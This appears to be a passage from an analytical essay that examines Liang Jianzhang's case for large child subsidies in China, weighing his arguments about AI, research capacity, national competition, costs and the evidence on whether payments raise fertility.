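Kenneth Rogoff, an economist at Harvard, argued in a 2018 column for Project Syndicate that China's advantage in labour could become a handicap as AI reshapes the economy. If machines can do the work, hundreds of millions of workers add much less to a country's strength, and they still need an income.

Rogoff was writing about workers in general, and Liang could have answered in 2018 that innovation would still need people. That answer is weaker now, because AI has begun to do research. The evaluator METR tracks how long a task, usually in software, would take a skilled person if AI can complete it half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up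 to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports how well the company's agents perform tasks from its own research. In October, they completed without help an estimated 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

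What this means for Liang's argument depends on whether AI makes researchers more productive or replaces them. If AI makes every researcher five times as productive in both countries, a country with twice as many researchers still does twice as much research. If AI can do the research alone, the amount of research depends on how much compute a country can run. OpenAI's agents still fail at about half of these fairly short tasks, so for now AI mostly makes researchers more productive. But it already makes compute more important. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year.

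Timing also weakens Liang's argument. The small generations born since 2017 will become old enough to do research in the 2040s. AI would have to stop improving quite soon for the number of human researchers to matter as much then as it does today.

Liang expects the share of people who work as innovators to rise from about 2% of the population to 5% or even 10%, because AI will leave little routine work. At 2%, China has about 28 million innovators today. With half the population and a 5% share, it would have 35 million, which undermines his warning about falling births.

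### Does control of AI need a large population?

Liang also told Gordon that "we need more people, otherwise we'll just yield our control to AI." On the podcast he described three possible futures: humans continue to manage AI, AI looks after humans as a mother looks after her children, or AI keeps them as pets or slaves. He thinks humans can keep managing AI only if the population is large, well educated and hardworking.

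Liang supports this by comparing brain cells with the parameters of AI models, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. In the CEOInterviews transcript, he estimates that the world's brain cells outnumber these "digital brain cells" by tens of thousands, or perhaps a million, to one, and that the balance will reverse in 10 or 15 years. Meanwhile, he says, China's population is halving with each generation.

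These figures weaken his conclusion. To close a gap of 10,000 to one in ten years, or a million to one in 15, the number of parameters has to double about every nine months. Doubling the human population would therefore delay the reversal by only nine months, and would take decades. Parameters are more like the connections between brain cells than the cells themselves. Counting connections would put the reversal some years later, but doubling the population would still delay it by only nine months.

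A better argument is that people need enough expertise and time to check what AI does, and a country short of workers will hand over more decisions to it. Findings by Acemoglu and colleagues give this some support, suggesting that a scarcity of young workers speeds up automation. But firms also delegate to AI because it is cheaper and faster than people, and they would do so in a growing population too.

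Checking a powerful AI system also takes specialised skill and access to the system, and more births don't guarantee either. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, which makes it harder for outsiders to audit them or test claims about safety. Better methods for understanding and monitoring models would help directly, as would laws that require access. More people would help mainly if some of them worked on those methods, and a country can train more specialists without more births.

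Liang is more convincing about small countries. He says they can only buy AI from the United States and China and leave most critical decisions to them. But this is a poor reason to worry about China's population, which even if it halved would still be twice that of the United States today.

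## How the argument appears in Liang's policy proposals

Liang's main demand is that the Chinese state pay parents much more, and for much longer. In their October 2025 essay on the trade dispute, he and Huang Wenzheng, a demographer who runs YuWa, based this demand directly on national competition. To preserve the scale effect, they asked for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan a month per child plus large tax breaks, which would cost perhaps 5% of GDP or more. According to Caixin, they wanted to raise the fertility rate above 2.1 and keep the population above 1 billion.

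His columns have mentioned the United States much less since then. Caixin's pages for Liang list 15 columns and reports between January and 20 September 2026, and none of their titles mentions the United States. The foreign countries named in the titles are mostly Asian, such as South Korea and Singapore. Two long columns from October 2026, which contain his latest demands, do not mention the United States either, although in one he warns that China's national strength would halve. A May column on AI mentions China and the United States, but only as countries whose large populations supply data and talent.

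The China–US rivalry is more prominent in Liang's English-language interviews, where the hosts bring it up. In China he relies mostly on arguments that don't depend on competition with the United States. That is probably sensible, since few couples will have a child to help their country compete in technology.

### Family costs, consumer demand and future taxpayers

Family welfare is the most frequent of these arguments. Caixin's *China’s Demographic Fix Starts With Affordable Childcare* (2026) puts the average monthly price of early childcare at 60.5% of disposable income per person. In a column for International Workers' Day, Liang called parenting a job that deserves a salary. He argues in Caixin's *China’s Demographic Crisis Requires a Radical Solution* (2026) that parents bear the cost of raising children, while everyone else gains future workers, taxpayers and pension contributors.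 Because parents can't charge for that benefit, people have fewer children than would be best for society.

Liang wants the state to fund child-rearing subsidies with bonds of about 30 years, so that today's children help to repay the debt as adults. In Caixin's *China Should Issue Long-Term Bonds to Boost Child-Rearing Subsidies* (2025), he calculates that an average payment of 1,500 yuan a month costs 324,000 yuan per child over 18 years. He estimates that an average university graduate pays 1.8 to 3.2 million yuan in taxes and social security over a 40-year career. The plan is fair to the next generation only if births rise, because otherwise a small generation has to repay the debt as well as pay for its parents' pensions.

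In his January 2026 Caixin column, *China Can Afford the Ultimate Stimulus*, Liang argues from consumer demand. China has 17% of the world's people and produces 30% of the world's manufacturing output, while prices are falling and factories stand idle. He argues that families would spend the money they received, putting the idle factories to use without causing inflation.

Timing weakens the case for the January plan as a stimulus. The plan would cost 4.32 trillion yuan a year only once 18 years' worth of children were receiving payments. If it started with newborns alone, the first year would cost about 240 billion yuan, or 0.2% of GDP, which is a small stimulus. Including older children from the start would make the stimulus substantial, but most of the money would then go to parents for children they already have.

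### The amounts

The proposals vary a good deal. Where Liang gives no yearly total, the table's figure is based on his usual assumptions of 10 million births a year and a GDP of 140 trillion yuan.

| Date | Payment per child | Total per child | Yearly cost when fully in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| National subsidy since 2025 | 3,600 yuan a year to age 3 | 10,800 yuan | about 0.1 trillion yuan (0.07% of GDP) |
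| October 2025, with Huang | 1,000–3,000 yuan a month | – | 5% of GDP or more, with other support |
| December 2025 and May 2026 | 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 yuan a month by birth order, to age 18 | 324,000 yuan on average | 3.2 trillion yuan (2.3%), calculated |
| January 2026 | 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 yuan a month by birth order, to age 18 | 432,000 yuan on average | 4.32 trillion yuan (3.1%) |
| Mid-October 2026 | no fixed schedule | at least 200,000 yuan | 2 trillion yuan (1.4%) |
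| Late October 2026 | 2,000 yuan a month to age 18 | 432,000 yuan | 4.32 trillion yuan (3.1%), calculated |

YuWa's 2026 cost report estimates that a child costs a Chinese family 578,800 yuan from pregnancy preparations to age 18, or 2,544 yuan a month. The total is about six times GDP per head. The national subsidy covers less than 2% of this total. Liang's proposed minimum of 200,000 yuan would cover about a third, and payments of 2,000 yuan a month would cover three quarters.

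YuWa puts the average cost at 713,000 yuan in cities and 392,000 in the countryside. A payment of 2,000 yuan a month would more than cover the rural cost but only about 60% of the urban one. It might therefore raise births most in rural areas, and the benefit to innovation would then depend heavily on the quality of rural schools.

Huang has also asked for more than Liang's minimum. In *生养小孩也是工作，该有体面收入* ("Raising children is work too, and deserves a decent income", 2026), an interview with the magazine 南风窗, he said that stabilising births would take at least 20 to 50 times the present total per child, or 216,000 to 540,000 yuan.

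To show that China can afford this, Liang points out that it refunded 2.13 trillion yuan of tax to exporters in 2025, slightly more than the 2 trillion he asked for in mid-October. China also invests about 40% of its GDP, compared with 23–27% worldwide, and he thinks much of the new infrastructure earns little. In his late October column, *义务教育应该延伸为义务养育* (2026) ("Compulsory education should extend to child-rearing"), he adds that the school system was built for about 16 million births a year and now needs to serve half as many, so some of its budget could go to parents.

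Cash is the largest part of the programme, but YuWa's report also proposes phasing out the senior high school entrance exam, according to Caixin, and Liang wants the university entrance exam to count for less. He thinks exam pressure makes children more expensive and discourages young people from having them. His call for easier immigration is based on the mobility effect and has little to do with births.

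Since 2023, Trip.com has paid its employees 10,000 yuan a year for each newborn until the child's fifth birthday, according to Gordon. The total of 50,000 yuan per child is nearly five times the national subsidy. Bi mentioned in his interview that Liang is also starting a one-billion fund to help doctoral students have children.

### AI and the three mismatches

In March 2026 Liang published *AI时代的生育危机和系统性应对* ("The birth crisis in the AI age and a systematic response"), which connects AI to births more closely than his other columns do. Caixin's *The AI Economy Is Accelerating the Global Baby Bust* (2026) appears to be an English version. Liang argues that AI takes over the routine tasks companies used to give beginners, so there are fewer entry-level jobs and they pay less. The remaining jobs demand more skill. Young people respond by studying for longer, which delays their first proper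 income and therefore marriage and children. Parents also spend more on each child's education, and chatbots and personalised entertainment take up time that people might have spent on family life.

Liang says that this worsens three existing mismatches, in timing, in costs and benefits, and in location. People have to establish a career in the same years they would have children. Families pay for children, while society benefits. Local governments pay to support families, but the talented young people they helped raise move away. He concludes that markets can't correct these mismatches and that the central government has to pay.

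Only the timing mismatch has much to do with AI. The location mismatch is the best argument for national funding, because a poor province gains little from children who grow up and move to Shenzhen. The economist Yang Songtao makes a similar point in *构建激励相容的生育支持政策体系* (2026) ("Building a birth-support system with compatible incentives").

Liang relies on a Harvard study of about 285,000 American companies as evidence that entry-level jobs are being lost. Caixin's *How AI Is Squeezing Young People’s Family Plans* (2025) reports the study's main finding, that the number of junior employees at companies that adopted generative AI fell by 7.7% in relative terms within six quarters. As evidence that young people are spending longer in education, he notes that Fudan University in Shanghai planned to enrol 12,000 graduate students in 2025 but only 4,000 undergraduates. Fudan is one of China's most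 selective universities, so these figures are weak evidence about young people in general.

AI can't have started the decline, which began long before companies used generative AI. The average age at which Chinese women first marry rose from 23.3 in 2000 to 28.0 in 2020, and the marriage rate had been falling since 2013. Liang claims that AI will speed up the trend, which is plausible but hard to test so far. The Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?* also argues that AI is more likely to lower birth rates than to raise them. AI could still raise them, and Liang accepts that it might give young people more time and money for a family.

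### Would the money raise births?

Liang told Gordon that each 1% of GDP spent on pro-family policies raises the fertility rate by about 0.1. Starting from China's present rate, this gives

F = 0.98 + 0.1s,

where F is the fertility rate and s is the additional spending as a percentage of GDP. At 5% of GDP, F is 1.48. The next generation would then be about 70% as large as its parents', instead of a little under half. That is a big improvement, but well short of the 2.1 that Liang and Huang were aiming for in October 2025. To reach 2.1, China would have to spend (2.1 − 0.98) ÷ 0.1, or about 11% of GDP, every year.

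Liang acknowledged that raising the fertility rate by one child per woman would take 10% of GDP, which in China is "about two years of economic growth". The comparison is fair if growth stays near 5%, since living standards would permanently be about two years behind where they would otherwise be. If growth slows, as his theory predicts for an ageing country, 10% of GDP would equal more than two years of growth.

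Liang is far more optimistic in his mid-October column, where he forecasts that paying about 108,000 yuan per child over six years could raise the fertility rate to 1.30. At that rate China would have about 9.5 million births a year, so the policy would cost around 1 trillion yuan, or 0.7% of GDP. By his own rule, this spending should raise the fertility rate by only 0.07, but he expects a rise of 0.32. That is more than 0.4 for each 1% of GDP. If that ratio held for larger sums, China could reach replacement level by spending about 2.5% of GDP instead of 11%. Whether his programme is affordable depends largely on which estimate is more accurate.

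The October forecast seems to be based on South Korea, which increased its payments in January 2024. Its fertility rate fell from 0.98 in 2018 to 0.72 in 2023, then rose to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.80 in 2025. Liang expects 0.90 for 2026. South Korea spends about 0.35% of its GDP on child allowances, so the rule predicts a rise of less than 0.04, but the rate had already risen by 0.08 by 2025. If the payments caused the whole increase, the rule underestimates their effect. But some couples had probably put off marriage and children during the pandemic and were catching up, which would have raised the rate without any new money.

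Liang's other success story is Tianmen, a city in Hubei province. Caixin's *China Needs to Pay Parents and Pay a Lot* (2025) reports that births there rose by 17% in 2024, after the city introduced generous payments. Births across China also rose that year, by about 6%, helped by postponed births and the popularity of the Year of the Dragon. Tianmen's increase was much larger, but a single year's increase in one city doesn't show that the effect lasts.

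Many researchers doubt that governments can do much to raise fertility. "No country has successfully raised fertility with government policies," the sociologist Wang Feng says in the California Post's *China is facing a birthrate crisis* (2026). Asia Society's *Can Beijing Preserve Growth and Stability amid Rapid Demographic Change?* predicts that cash and housing subsidies will leave China's fertility flat because jobs are insecure, housing is expensive and women do most of the caring. It also questions whether indebted local governments can pay, though this is less of a problem for Liang's proposal, which relies on national bonds. The economist Cai Fang thinks one-off payments and tax breaks have little effect by themselves. 聊一波财经 (2026) reports his alternative, a welfare system that also covers education, work, health and old age, modeled on Sweden's since the 1930s. However, Sweden's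 fertility rate is now well below replacement level.

Liang can answer that nobody has tried hard enough. Under his rule, the sums most governments spend would raise fertility by a few hundredths, which is easy to miss among all the other influences. South Korea's payments come to 0.58 times GDP per head for each child, and Japan's to 0.46. A Taiwanese scheme worth 0.91 times GDP per head passed the legislature in July 2026 but had not begun by mid-October. Liang's minimum for China is about twice GDP per head. (His figures for Hong Kong look three times too high. They count HK$20,000 a year for three years, but his September column describes a bonus per newborn under a scheme that runs for three years.)

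If this answer is right, the evidence against small payments does not refute the rule, but there is also little evidence for large ones. The closest test is in Europe, where France, Sweden and Norway spend more than 3% of GDP on family welfare. Liang considers this an important reason for their higher fertility. All three are still below replacement level, though, and France's rate is now about the same as that of the United States, which spends a much smaller share of its GDP on families. Huang expects very large payments to have a disproportionately large effect because they could change how people raise children. This is possible, but it is a guess, because no country has paid such amounts.

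The rule also undermines Liang's comparison of subsidies with future taxes. Under the December 2025 plan, spending 2.3% of GDP would lift the fertility rate from 0.98 to 1.21. Only about one birth in five would be additional, but the state would pay for all five, so each additional child would cost it around 1.7 million yuan. This is close to the lower end of the 1.8 to 3.2 million yuan that Liang expects a graduate to pay in taxes and contributions. That revenue arrives decades later, not every child becomes a graduate, and the state has to fund schools and pensions out of it. The payments could still be fair to parents, but they look like a good investment only if the effect is nearer to his October forecast.

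### A 25-year delay

Even if China adopted Liang's plan today, the first additional children would be born in late 2027. They would turn 25 in 2052 and 30 in 2057, and Liang thinks people are most innovative at around 30. He expects China's period of strength to end between 2036 and 2046, before any of these children could add to the supply of researchers. If anything, the country would have slightly fewer resources for research in the meantime, since it would spend more on children and their parents would have less time for work.

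The physicist Steve Hsu makes the same point on a podcast hosted by Khan, saying that young people already born will power China's rise for another 30 to 40 years. Noah Smith, in Asia Times' *Let's save the human species* (2026), expects the decline to start reducing China's vitality around mid-century. An AI race is therefore a poor reason to pay for births now, unless it is still undecided in the 2050s and still depends on human researchers.

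Other parts of Liang's programme would work sooner. A foreign researcher can contribute in the year she arrives, and a 15-year-old who no longer has to take the high-school entrance exam will be 25 in ten years. If the aim is to lead in AI, these reforms deserve more attention than he gives them.

The government still has reasons to act on births now. Because the number of potential mothers is shrinking, the same fertility rate will produce fewer children the longer it waits. Forecasts about AI may also be wrong, and a country that finds in 2050 that it needs more young people can't produce them quickly. More births would help pensions, the tax base and the size of the economy whichever country leads in AI. Parents would also receive the money at once, which would help them even if few have another child. Most of these reasons come from Liang's arguments about families and future taxpayers,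 and they support his proposals better than the rivalry with the United States does.

### What China has adopted

The government's work report of March 2025 included a promise of childcare subsidies for the first time, according to MERICS, a German research institute on China. The government announced the national scheme on 28 July 2025 and backdated it to 1 January. For 2026 the central government provided 99.9 billion yuan, 10.6% more than the year before, and local contributions bring the total to about 110 billion. The state has also waived tuition for the last year of public preschool since autumn 2025.

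Medical costs are falling too. Since 1 October 2026, insured women in Shanghai have paid nothing for standard prenatal checks and covered hospital births. Liang welcomed the rules but considered them insufficient because most of the expense comes after the birth. In an October headline, the business outlet Yicai reported that having a baby would become almost free nationwide this year.

In *Why Xi's Pro-Natalist Turn is Failing*, Thornton judges that few reversals of reproductive policy have been as visibly ineffective as China's. The birth figures support her view of the measures since 2016 as a whole, but they provide almost no evidence yet about the national subsidy, because nearly all the babies born in 2025 were conceived before Beijing announced it. Births in 2026 will provide the first real evidence, although Liang himself expects a fertility rate close to 2025's. The subsidy was still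 at its original level in October 2026.
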